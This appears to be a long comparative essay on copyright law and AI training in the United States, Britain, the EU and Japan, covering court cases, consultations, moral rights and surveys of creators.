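Anthropic settled before a jury could consider its library of pirated books. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of almost half a million books, before lawyers' fees. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

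Alsup had already found the training lawful, so the settlement was not payment for it. Anthropic faced a trial over how it had obtained and stored the books. Under his ruling, a company that bought and scanned the same books could train on them without paying the authors a licence fee. The settlement covered only books with a timely American copyright registration, which many British authors lacked.

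Copyright owners won a clearer victory on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence. The start-up had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool, and the court ruled that this was not fair use. It distinguished the ROSS tool, which helped lawyers find existing cases, from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open.

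The *ROSS* case is also very different from the campaign literature's account of rich technology companies taking from struggling artists. Westlaw belongs to the large publisher Thomson Reuters, and ROSS had closed years before the ruling because it could not afford the lawsuit. The ruling suggests that American courts care about whether a trained system competes with its source, regardless of which side has more money.

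The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. So nobody can yet say whether most AI training in the United States was infringement, let alone theft.

### British policy since 2024

The law is clearer in Britain. A company that copies protected works there for commercial AI training needs a licence, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026). British creators therefore already have the exclusive right that American creators are asking their courts to recognise, which is why the authors at the London Book Fair told the government not to *legalise* theft.

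The right is weaker in practice because companies can train their models abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The English ruling described earlier therefore concerned the finished model, not its training.

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a new copyright exception for AI training, with an opt-out for copyright owners. A public consultation on this and three other options ran until 25 February 2025. The table, based on the government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows the preferences of the roughly 10,100 people and organisations who used the online survey. Another 1,400 replied by email, with broadly similar views.

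| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88 per cent |
| Leave the law as it is | 7 per cent |
| Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3 per cent |
| Broad exception without an opt-out | 0.5 per cent |
| No preference given | 1.5 per cent |

The 88 per cent does not measure public opinion, though campaigners sometimes quote it as if it did. The respondents chose themselves, and most came from the creative industries. A songwriter has much more reason to fill in a government survey on copyright than someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails. More than 3,000 responses were based on template letters or survey answers that interested organisations had circulated, but these distorted the result less. Even if all 3,000 had come through the online survey and asked for licensing, support for licensing would still be about 83 per cent without them.

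Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions. This is some evidence that the British don't share a single attitude to copying, since respondents divided largely by how they earn their living.

Few people on either side supported the opt-out. Creators thought it would be impractical. Hutiri and colleagues explain that an artist cannot find every copy of her picture online or object to every AI system, and that an objection is too late once a model has learned from the work. Some AI developers and researchers complained that the opt-out would still be stricter than the rules in other countries. Elton John and Paul McCartney criticised the government's stance, and Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, says in ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026) that she also heard concerns from many people who are not famous.

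On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option", as Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports. The government said that it had too little evidence that a looser law would bring much AI investment to Britain, and that it would not change the law until it was confident of the results. But it proposed ending a protection, in force since 1988, for computer-generated works with no human author.

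Britain's culture can't have changed much in those 15 months. The government more likely retreated because it faced organised opposition and was anxious not to damage the country's large creative industries.

Creators have gained little else since then. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the works they train on. It passed 10,000 signatures in August 2026, a tenth of the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government replied that it was still reviewing how much transparency would be useful and workable. In October, Dinenage complained to a minister that it was unclear which department was in charge of the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

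### What creators and the public think

Campaign statements show what organised creators want, but interviews give a better idea of how individuals reason. Kyi and colleagues recruited their 20 participants through personal contacts and the freelancing website Fiverr. Only three lived in the United States and one in Britain, so the study can suggest reasons but can't establish what American or British creators believe.

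Its participants objected to AI training less uniformly than the campaigns imply. Many employees thought their salary already covered the use of work they did for their company, though they wanted extra money if the company kept using it after they left. Several cared much more about their personal projects. The British participant, a creative writer, worried that a publisher would buy her work and then make new versions of it without giving her a share. Some would allow training now but might refuse if AI became good enough to take their jobs. These distinctions suggest that the participants did not see training simply as theft.

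There is less evidence about the general public. Publishers Weekly reports that Newton-Rex has cited a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours AI regulation. In it, 66 per cent of respondents thought AI companies should need permission to train on publicly available data, and 74 per cent wanted rights holders to be paid. Both questions were about what the rules should be, not whether training is theft, and people may support payment because they dislike large technology companies or fear for their own jobs.

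The survey contrasts with the one from 1988, in which most Americans called a fee on home taping unfair. The two surveys used different questions, so they cannot show a trend. It is also easier to support paying musicians when someone else pays, and AI companies would pay for training licences, whereas ordinary people would have paid the taping fee themselves.

People can object to unlicensed training and still use AI, just as they can use any product and want its maker to pay suppliers. In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) compare the 88 per cent from the British consultation with an Adobe survey in which 86 per cent of creators, across eight countries, said they used generative AI. Adobe sells such tools, and the two surveys reached different people. Woodbridge, who runs a British creative studio that uses AI daily, regards both figures as true.

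Some Western creators defend unlicensed training. Authors Alliance, an American group for writers who want their work to reach a wide audience, has argued that training can be fair use. Since 2023, the novelist Cory Doctorow has argued that a new right over training would not help most artists, because publishers, studios and record companies would demand that right in their contracts and keep the money. He would rather artists bargained collectively, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in their 2023 strike.

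The interviews give this argument some support. A Canadian software engineer told Kyi and colleagues that his employer could do whatever it wanted with his code, so "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". A right to refuse would help him little, while a novelist with a large readership and a good agent might benefit considerably.

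## Authors' rights, file sharing and AI training in continental Europe

A French novelist can sell the right to publish her book, but not her right to have her name on it or to object if someone distorts it. French law treats a work as an extension of its author's person, so these moral rights last for ever and she cannot give them up. American federal law has no equivalent for novelists, since its main statute on moral rights covers only paintings, sculptures and some other visual art.

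John Huston directed *The Asphalt Jungle* in black and white, and the American company that later owned the film colourised it, which American law allowed. But when a French television channel planned to show the colourised version, Huston's children and the film's co-writer sued, and in 1991 France's highest civil court ruled in their favour.

German law also ties a work closely to its author, who can license her copyright but can't transfer it during her lifetime. The philosopher Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the reasoning in 1785, arguing that a book is a speech from the author to the public, so a pirate publisher makes the author speak against his will.

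British and American lawyers have more often defended copyright as an incentive. On this view, the public gives writers a limited monopoly so that they will write more books, and the monopoly should be no larger than that requires. The American law professor Jane Ginsburg, in *A Tale of Two Copyrights*, quotes the British historian Lord Macaulay, who called copyright "exceedingly bad" but tolerated it because it helped spread useful works.

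Ginsburg doubts that the two traditions began so far apart. Defenders of authors' rights still quote the French deputy Isaac Le Chapelier, who in 1791 called a writer's work the most personal of all properties, but he was speaking of unpublished work. He thought a published work belonged in principle to the public, and the author's control over it was a temporary exception. A French law of 1793 required authors to deposit copies of a book with the national library before they could sue anyone for copying it.

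Americans often spoke of authors' natural rights. Massachusetts declared in 1783 that a man owned nothing more fully than the product of his mind's labour. *The Statute of Anne*, a study of how Americans saw the British copyright act of 1710, finds that they at first praised it both for serving the public and for protecting authors' property.

French judges developed moral rights mainly in the nineteenth century, and parliament did not write them into a statute until 1957. Peter Baldwin's history *The Copyright Wars* treats the transatlantic difference as one of emphasis, though people have fought over it for more than two centuries. French regard for the author as a person is therefore old enough to count as inherited culture, but it took its present legal form well after the first copyright laws.

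### Moral rights and AI

Moral rights can support a complaint about AI that payment does not settle. Suppose a chatbot produces a clumsy verse and names the German songwriter Reinhard Mey as its author. A licence fee would pay Mey for the use of his song, but readers would still think he had written the verse.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Part of its claim concerned altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the original writers. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the Munich Regional Court dismissed this part. GEMA had based it on the general right of personality, which protects people's reputation and identity, and not on the moral rights in copyright law, so a moral rights claim over distorted output remains possible.

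A moral rights claim is harder to make against training itself. An author who complains of distortion normally needs a distorted version that someone can see, and training doesn't show the public anything. It is also unclear where a model's developer would put the credits. Moral rights protect particular works, so an AI imitation of a painter's style does not distort any one of her paintings.

In 2023, members of the French National Assembly proposed a bill requiring AI-generated works to carry the names of the authors whose works had made them possible. For a picture from a model trained on billions of images, this would have required a very long list of names. The bill lapsed when the president dissolved the Assembly in June 2024.

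Moral rights might still matter, because the European Union (EU) has left them to national law. A French author could in principle object to distortion of their work even where an EU exception covers the copying. But the main European rulings on AI so far have depended on copying and the use of output, with moral rights playing little part.

### The Pirate Bay and its supporters

Swedish law recognises moral rights too, but in the 2000s Sweden was home to the Pirate Bay, a website that helped millions of people share films and music without permission. In April 2009 the Stockholm District Court convicted four men of assisting copyright infringement through the site. It sentenced each to a year in prison and ordered them to pay about 30 million kronor in damages. An appeals court later shortened three of the prison terms but raised the damages to 46 million kronor.

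The verdict helped the Pirate Party, which Swedish activists had founded in 2006 to reform copyright. Its membership more than doubled within a week. That June it won 7.1 per cent of the Swedish vote in the European Parliament election, enough for a seat.

Some of those voters may have supported the party for reasons other than free music. The party also campaigned against state surveillance, which Sweden had recently expanded, and European elections tend to attract protest votes. In the national election the following year, the party won less than 1 per cent of the vote.

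Måns Svensson and Stefan Larsson, who study law and society at Lund University, surveyed about a thousand Swedes aged 15 to 25 in early 2009 and repeated the survey later that year. Between the two surveys, a new law made it easier for copyright owners to identify file sharers through their internet providers. File sharing fell somewhat, but respondents felt little social pressure against it in either survey. The threat of being caught seems to have changed some respondents' behaviour without changing what they and their friends considered acceptable.

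The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang found that Swedish internet traffic fell by about a sixth after the law took effect and that music sales rose, but most of the effect faded within about six months. Spotify, a Swedish company, had a more lasting influence. By 2013 streaming brought in most of the Swedish record industry's income. This fits the explanation based on prices and convenience better than one based on culture, since many people switched to a legal service even though the court cases had not made them ashamed of file sharing.

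Swedes who supported file sharing would not necessarily have approved of AI training. The Pirate Party wanted people to share works freely when no money was involved, but it would have kept copyright over commercial uses for five years. Even under the party's proposal, an AI company that trained a paid product on a new album would have needed permission. In September 2025 the Swedish songwriters' society, Stim, introduced a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs for a fee.

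### A European compromise on home copying

Many European countries pair private copying with a levy, as Japan did with the MiniDisc. West Germany had the idea almost three decades earlier, after GEMA tried to stop people from taping music at home without a licence. GEMA even wanted dealers to take the identity card details of anyone who bought a tape recorder. In 1964 the Federal Court of Justice refused, partly because enforcing copyright inside people's homes would invade their privacy. The following year parliament allowed home taping and made tape recorder manufacturers pay a levy.

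Since 2001, EU law has let member states allow private copying only if rights holders receive fair compensation, which most states provide through levies. In Germany and France the levies now cover smartphones, while Japan never extended its levy to the iPod. The levies do not make file sharing legal, because the EU's top court held in 2014 that the private copying exception does not apply to copies from unlawful sources.

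Britain tried to allow private copying without a levy in 2014, but the High Court struck the rule down the next year because the government had too little evidence that rights holders would suffer no real harm. British people therefore had less legal freedom than Germans to copy a CD they had bought, despite Germany's stronger attachment to authors' rights.

Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, has proposed a similar solution for AI, with a levy on systems whose output competes with human work. But the EU already had a different rule when generative AI arrived.

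### The EU's opt-out

A 2019 EU directive allows people to copy works for text and data mining. Its definition of this, which Szpunar quotes in his opinion, is "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends.

*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) describes two exceptions in the directive. Universities, other research organisations and institutions such as museums can mine works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Anyone else, including a company, can mine works it can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. A company may keep its copies only as long as it needs them for the mining. An owner therefore has an exclusive right against companies only if she knows that she has to opt out.

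The EU adopted this rule more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, when few novelists had reason to worry about data mining. Stober, a computer scientist, and Dornis, a lawyer, argue that training generative AI is not data mining, because data mining extracts knowledge from works, whereas generative training teaches a model to produce things that resemble them. In their view, a program that identifies the key of a song would qualify as data mining, but one that composes a similar song would not.

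The main weakness of their argument is that the directive's wording covers *any* technique for generating information from data. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also counts against it. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting the data-mining opt-out, which would make little sense if lawmakers thought the exception had nothing to do with training. But Stober and Dornis make a fair point that nobody seriously considered generative AI when the directive was written.

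The AI Act also requires those companies to publish a summary of their training material. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The summary doesn't have to list individual works, so a novelist may still be unable to find out whether a company trained on her book.

Biga (2026) defends the opt-out in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, as preferable to a system in which companies need a licence for every work. Biga acknowledges that no rule can fully satisfy both sides, and thinks that creators can still rely on copyright when an AI system's output copies their work. That would do little for an illustrator who objects to competition from AI pictures that do not copy hers.

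### Three German cases

German courts have produced much of Europe's early case law on AI training. In the first case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had built a free dataset of almost six billion links to pictures, paired with descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency to check that the description matched it. The agency's terms of use forbade automated downloads.

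In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. It thought the general exception also applied, because the agency had stated its objection in ordinary English, which software could not reliably interpret when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

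GEMA's case against OpenAI concerned the finished model. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT, with its online search switched off, for the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", and it returned altered versions. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) compared these with the originals in its judgment of 11 November 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), and concluded that the model had memorised the songs. The court held that the lyrics were copied into the weights, even though nobody could point to a separate file that contained them.

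The court accepted that the data-mining exception covers copies a company makes while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover copies of works inside the model, because these are not merely preparation for data mining. It ordered OpenAI to stop using the lyrics without permission, to disclose its income from them and to pay damages. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026).

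The Hamburg and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to. LAION made a temporary copy to build a dataset, while OpenAI's model could reproduce much of a song on request. A developer could comply with both rulings by respecting opt-outs and preventing memorisation, though the Munich court noted that researchers have no complete way to prevent it.

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against the American music generator Suno. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), GEMA gave Suno only the lyrics, title and style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool", and obtained music that closely resembled the originals. Some results took as many as 176 attempts, but the Munich court still found that the model had memorised the music. It also held that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings, because it had evaded YouTube's copy protection to get them (Morrison Foerster, *Munich Regional Court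 Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*).

Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the German judges applied American law to the training. They decided all four fair use factors against Suno. In London, by contrast, Getty abandoned its training claim. The German judgment is not final, and it is a first-instance court's reading of foreign law.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

In the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's top court, Like Company, the owner of a Hungarian news site, accuses Google of training its Gemini chatbot on the site's articles and reproducing them in Gemini's answers. The case began with a 579-word article the site published in July 2023 about a pop singer who wanted to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton (Bonadio, 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*).

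The court heard the case in March 2026, and Szpunar gave his advice on 3 November. He thinks the judges should not answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. But he says the data-mining exception generally allows AI training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar would bar developers from taking works from obvious pirate sites or getting round technical protection, and would require them to respect opt-outs.

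Szpunar accepts robots.txt, the usual file for turning crawlers away, as a valid way to opt out. He thinks even an objection in a website's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The English sentence that did not protect Kneschke's photograph in 2021 might therefore be a valid opt-out today.

The Advocate General is stricter about chatbots that look up articles to answer a question. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he says Gemini can tell users the facts about the dolphins because publishers do not own the news. But Google may infringe the publisher's right if Gemini repeats the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original, or if it bypasses a paywall to read the article.

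Thibault Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. A right to refuse is of little use to a small news site that can't afford to exercise it.

The court was still considering its judgment in November 2026. If the judges follow Szpunar and leave the training questions unanswered, the German dispute over memorised works will probably continue. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court had declined to refer the OpenAI case to them because it thought the data-mining exception clearly did not apply.

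In December 2025, French senators introduced a bill to address the problem of evidence that weakened Like Company's case. Courts would presume that an AI company had used a work if there were signs that made this likely, and the company could then try to prove otherwise. Biga counts such a presumption among the major barriers to AI development that the EU's present rules avoid. But the company knows what it trained on and the author usually does not, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company.

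### Europe and the United States

An author's objection has more legal effect in the EU than in the United States. Judge Alsup's ruling would let Anthropic train on a novel it had bought even if the author had publicly objected. Under Szpunar's reading of EU law, a valid opt-out would prevent a company from relying on the data-mining exception.

Yet an author who never opted out could have a stronger claim under American law than under European law. Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution might help her even if no output copied her book. On Szpunar's reading, the European exception would normally cover the same training, and she could complain only about a model or an output that reproduced her work.

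Judges on both sides of the Atlantic have been suspicious of pirated sources, and they protect a work's expression but not its facts. But they disagree about memorisation. The Munich court treated it as infringement in itself, while Chhabria considered it only as possible evidence of market harm, as Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. Neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's top court has ruled on whether generative AI training is lawful.

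The French and German idea of the author explains little of Europe's response to AI training. The EU's opt-out concerns permission, which companies can buy, whereas a French author cannot sell her moral rights. GEMA, which won the most important European rulings, wants AI companies to pay its members for both training and output. Many American campaigners who call AI training theft also want licences.

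## Japan's permission for AI training and the objections of Japanese creators

Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act generally lets a company copy a novel to train an AI model for profit, without paying the novelist and even if she has publicly refused. Japan has no equivalent of the European opt-out, which lets novelists keep their books out of most commercial AI training by objecting in a form that crawlers can read. Despite Japan's permissive law, Japanese creators object to AI training about as strongly as American and British ones do.

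### The non-enjoyment test

Article 30-4 allows people to use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if they do not aim to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. Ordinary reading, watching and listening count as enjoyment. Recording a film only to test a new video recorder does not, and neither does searching a million novels for statistical patterns. The article names data analysis as an example of non-enjoyment use, and Japanese lawyers generally treat AI training as data analysis.

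The permission does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the kind of work and the circumstances.

Japan adopted the first exception of this kind in 2009, as Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, explains in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). The rule let people copy and adapt works to analyse them by computer, except for databases compiled specially for data analysts. In 2018 the Diet replaced it with Article 30-4, which also lets people transmit works or hand them over for analysis, so one company can build a training dataset and pass it to another.

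Ueno considers the Japanese exception more robust than those of other countries. It covers companies as well as universities, and it does not require the user to have lawful access to the work. Downloading a pirated novel solely to train a model may therefore be lawful in Japan, whereas Judge Alsup doubted that an American company could ever justify it. But a developer that knowingly collects works from a pirate site is more likely to be liable if its AI later produces infringing copies, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Japanese chapter comes from a Tokyo law firm.

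### What the official guidance allows

In July 2023 a subcommittee that advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs began to discuss how Article 30-4 applied to generative AI. It met seven times and published its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" on 15 March 2024. Ueno was a member. The document is guidance, so judges may disagree with it.

Suppose a company trains a general image model on hundreds of millions of pictures, including an illustrator's drawings, and the model later produces a picture very like one of hers. The subcommittee considers that this alone does not normally show that the company had an enjoyment purpose when it trained the model. The training was lawful, though anyone who publishes the picture may infringe her copyright.

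If a fan trains the finished model further on her drawings to make it reproduce them, he is analysing the drawings, but he also wants people to enjoy them. The subcommittee concluded that Article 30-4 does not apply when both purposes are present, so he would need her permission. It added that further training on a small number of works may fall outside the exception even without such a clear intention.

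A model that often produces near-copies, although its developer did not intend it to, falls between these two cases. The subcommittee thought that a court could treat the near-copies as one sign of an enjoyment purpose if the model produced them "remarkably frequently". The subcommittee added "remarkably" after Ueno objected that the December 2023 draft, which lacked the word, might make businesses feel obliged to prevent any frequent resemblance.

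The members argued most about style. A company might train a model only on the fox illustrator's work and use it to make thousands of new pictures that look like hers without copying any drawing. Her clients might then stop hiring her. The prevailing view was that this does not unreasonably harm her interests as a copyright owner, because copyright does not protect style. Several members disagreed, arguing that her "interests" could include the commissions she loses to the model, even if no picture infringes. Theirs is the only minority opinion that the subcommittee recorded in the main text of the document.

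News publishers got slightly more protection. If a news site sells access to its articles as a database for analysis, a company that copies the articles from the public pages to avoid the fee may fall under the proviso. The same may be true if the site blocks AI crawlers and evidently plans to sell such a database. But the company would infringe only the copyright in the database, so the journalists who wrote the articles would have no claim. A robots.txt file alone does not amount to an opt-out, as Chambers explains.

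In July 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs told creators in a checklist that they could legally prevent unauthorised training by arranging for their works to be on sale as an AI training dataset. Ueno thinks this could mislead them, because under the subcommittee's reasoning they still could not forbid anyone to analyse their individual works.

### Why the rule met little resistance

The plan for Article 30-4 came from the copyright section of the Cultural Council, which advises the government and includes copyright scholars and people from the creative industries. In an April 2017 report, the section classed non-enjoyment uses among those that do not normally harm copyright owners. This was a reasonable assumption about the uses people then had in mind. For example, a plagiarism checker that compares a student's essay with thousands of books does not reduce the number of people who read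 those books.

In May 2018 a committee of the Diet's upper house resolved that uses covered by the old exceptions should remain covered. Ueno relies on the resolution to argue that the proviso should stay narrow. The illustrators who now object most loudly had little reason to follow this at the time, because the popular image generators appeared only in 2022.

The government heard from them once those generators had spread. The subcommittee received 24,938 comments on its draft between 23 January and 12 February 2024, only 73 of them from organisations. Britain, which has a little over half Japan's population, received about 11,500 responses to its ten-week consultation a year later. Japanese people were clearly not indifferent to the subject, although the number of comments does not show how many opposed the draft.

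The comparison with Britain is good evidence for the timing explanation. The Diet passed a broad exception with no opt-out in 2018, when hardly any creators felt threatened. The British government proposed a narrower exception in December 2024, when many did, and had to retreat. The EU passed its exception in 2019, also before most creators were paying attention, so such a rule did not require a distinctively Japanese attitude to copying.

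There is no good evidence that Article 30-4 grew out of the tolerance that let record rental flourish. Ueno traces the rule to statutes, committee reports and a parliamentary resolution, and does not mention the rental shops or public attitudes to copying. Rental would also have been a poor precedent for allowing AI training without payment, because the shops had to pay.

### The case for Article 30-4

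Since 2016 Ueno has encouraged Japan to use its exception, and he has called the country a "machine-learning paradise". He is referring to training, which the exception covers. Ordinary copyright still applies to what an AI model produces.

Japanese law is fairly strict about AI output. A copyright owner who sues must show that the AI-generated picture is similar to hers and depends on it. If the developer trained the model on her picture, courts are ordinarily expected to presume dependence, even if the user had never seen her picture. The user can try to prove that the model could not reproduce her expression. A court can order the user to stop using the AI-generated picture even if the copying was accidental, but the user would owe damages only if they were at least negligent.

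The basic argument for the rule is that copyright gives an author control over who enjoys her expression, and nobody reads her novel when software converts it into statistics. If the model later reproduces a chapter, she can sue over it. Otherwise, the public has received only what copyright leaves free to everyone.

Ueno defends the prevailing view of style on similar grounds. Programmers may take a rival's software apart to find out how it works, and Japanese lawyers agree that Article 30-4 allows this. If the programmers then write a competing program that uses only the unprotected algorithms, the rival may lose customers, but few people would say this makes the original analysis unlawful. Ueno also fears that a broader proviso would discourage companies from building specialised models.

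This is a strong argument about what copyright has traditionally protected, but a weaker answer to the illustrator whose clients have left. In 2017 the council assumed that analysing works does not normally hurt their owners. Plagiarism checkers never cast doubt on that assumption, but generative AI has. Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution is based on the same worry. Ueno can fairly reply that if lawmakers want to protect illustrators from competition, they should say so in a new law rather than stretch the word "interests" in an old one.

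Japanese experts do not divide neatly into two camps on this. Ueno cites the copyright scholar Yasuyuki Echi both for the permissive view that data analysis is always a non-enjoyment use and for the cautious view that training on a single creator's works may unreasonably harm that creator. Article 1 of the Act supports both sides. In Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970), it gives the Act's purpose as protecting authors' rights while paying attention to the "fair exploitation" of their works.

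### What the surveys found

In May 2023 Arts Workers Japan, an association of freelance creative workers, ran the best-known Japanese survey of creators' views on AI. Nearly 27,000 people responded, including illustrators, photographers and writers. The Japan Times (2023) reports that 93.8 per cent were worried about copyright infringement and 58.5 per cent about losing their jobs. One respondent said that a client had ended their contract "because I was told AI can generate pictures instantly".

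The association posted the survey openly online on 8 May and had 25,560 answers within a week, according to IIPLA's *A survey of Japan's arts workers finds harm from generative AI*. People already anxious about AI were more likely to find it, answer it and pass it on, so the 94 per cent figure does not measure what Japanese creators in general think. Reports differ on what the figure covers. The Japan Times gives it as the share worried about copyright infringement, while Otaku USA Magazine gives it as the share worried about AI, with infringement as a major concern. Under either description, a respondent could fear AI pictures that copy her characters and have no opinion about training.

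Respondents were less united on what to do. In the preliminary results, IIPLA counts 5,657 respondents, about 22 per cent, who called for government action such as a change in the law. They probably raised this in their own words, in which case many others may have agreed without writing it down.

The Freelance League of Japan later surveyed 24,991 people, of whom 54 per cent were illustrators and 15 per cent comic artists. Automaton West's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”* reports that 65.3 per cent strongly agreed that generative AI was a serious threat to creators' livelihoods, and another 23.3 per cent agreed somewhat. Far fewer, about 12 per cent, said that AI had reduced their income over the past year, and 2.7 per cent had lost more than half of it, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Those who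 had lost income described clients who set shorter deadlines and lower fees, and often required them to use AI.

In spring 2026 the Nikkei newspaper and a freelancers' association put a similar question to about 300 creators who work with images. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22 per cent had lost income because of AI, mostly because companies ordered less work. The samples are too different for the two figures to show a trend, but together the figures suggest that most of the fear was about the future, though a sizeable minority had already lost money.

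### Illustrators and voice actors

Japanese illustrators were protesting against AI imitation of their work before ChatGPT was released. In August 2022 a Tokyo company launched Mimic, a service that learned from a few dozen of an artist's drawings and produced new ones in the same style. The terms of use told people to upload only their own work, but illustrators pointed out that nothing stopped users from uploading someone else's. The company suspended the service within about a day, though it had probably broken no law. The incident shows that Japanese illustrators, many of whom accept or draw fan comics, could be quick to object to a machine that imitated them.

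Voice actors have a different legal problem, because copyright can protect a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. People make "AI covers" by training AI on a singer's or voice actor's voice and having it perform songs the person never sang. In October 2024 a group of well-known animation voice actors started a campaign called "No More Mudan Generative AI". *Mudan* means "without permission" or "without notice".

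In July 2026 the Justice Ministry presented a draft report on when using a famous person's voice or likeness is illegal. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to protect rights of voices over generative AI use* (2026) describes one of its examples, in which someone uses AI to make a voice actor seem to read an obscene text and posts the recording for profit. The ministry thought this could be illegal if the harm to the actor's sense of honour and peace of mind exceeded what a person should have to tolerate.

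The draft also discusses the right of publicity, which lets celebrities control the commercial value of their image. The ministry thought human impressionists generally do not infringe this right, because mimicry is a form of entertainment in itself. Its reasoning resembles the French idea of moral rights more than the American complaint about lost licence fees, since the actor in the example is hurt even if she loses no work.

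The ministry meant the draft as a guide for lawsuits and AI developers, partly because no Japanese court had yet ruled on such rights in a voice. The draft would not change the law. By October a court had dismissed the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's suit over AI voice cloning, but the games site Automaton West called the ruling an important precedent for protecting voices.

### Newspapers, film studios and OpenAI's Sora 2

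Three of Japan's largest newspapers have sued Perplexity, an American company whose AI search engine finds and summarises web pages. The Yomiuri Shimbun group sued in August 2025, and the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei sued jointly later that month. Each claimed about 2.2 billion yen, and the Yomiuri accused Perplexity of free riding on its reporters' work. The cases were still pending in September 2026.

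The newspapers have a better legal argument than an illustrator who objects to training. People read Perplexity's answers, so an answer that repeats a reporter's sentences is hard to call a non-enjoyment use. Article 47-5 also lets search and analysis services show small extracts of works alongside their results. A court may have to decide whether Perplexity's extracts were small enough and only incidental to its service. Chambers expects the cases to clarify the proviso to Article 30-4 as well.

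Film and animation companies protested over Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI launched on 30 September 2025. Four weeks later the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which fights piracy of Japanese works abroad, wrote to OpenAI. GamesRadar+ reports that CODA was acting for 36 companies, including the animation producers Aniplex and Toei. CODA had found that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese works, and concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on them.

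Piracy Monitor's *Japan* reproduces the letter's two requests: that OpenAI not train on members' works without their permission, and that it respond "sincerely" to their complaints about Sora 2's videos. OpenAI had reportedly offered to block works whose owners objected. CODA (2025) replied that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that a company cannot avoid liability by waiting for objections.

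This is a good answer for the videos, because someone who publishes a video of a recognisable animated character normally needs permission. But CODA's demand about training is harder to reconcile with Article 30-4, which allows most training without permission. CODA seems to have known this, because it said only that copying during training may infringe in cases like this one, where the model reproduces particular works. Under the subcommittee's reasoning, the companies would need to show that close copies were remarkably frequent, and even that might not be enough. OpenAI had also presumably trained Sora 2 outside Japan, so a Japanese court might have to apply foreign law.

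Some of the companies CODA represents are the kind of business that tolerates fan comics. They can stop tolerating a fan comic at any time, but OpenAI had offered them only a form to fill in.

### The disclosure code of August 2026

The government has so far responded by urging AI companies to be more transparent, without amending Article 30-4. The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (25 August 2026) reported a new set of principles for AI companies, including foreign firms that offer services in Japan. Under these non-binding principles, companies should publish an overview of their training data and the crawlers they use to collect it, and avoid pirate sites.

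A copyright owner can also ask whether a company trained on her work. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* gives the example of someone who finds an AI picture online that resembles her own and starts to prepare a lawsuit. Objecting to the training itself would not help her, but the company's answer could matter a great deal, because courts are expected to presume that the AI picture depends on hers if the company trained on hers.

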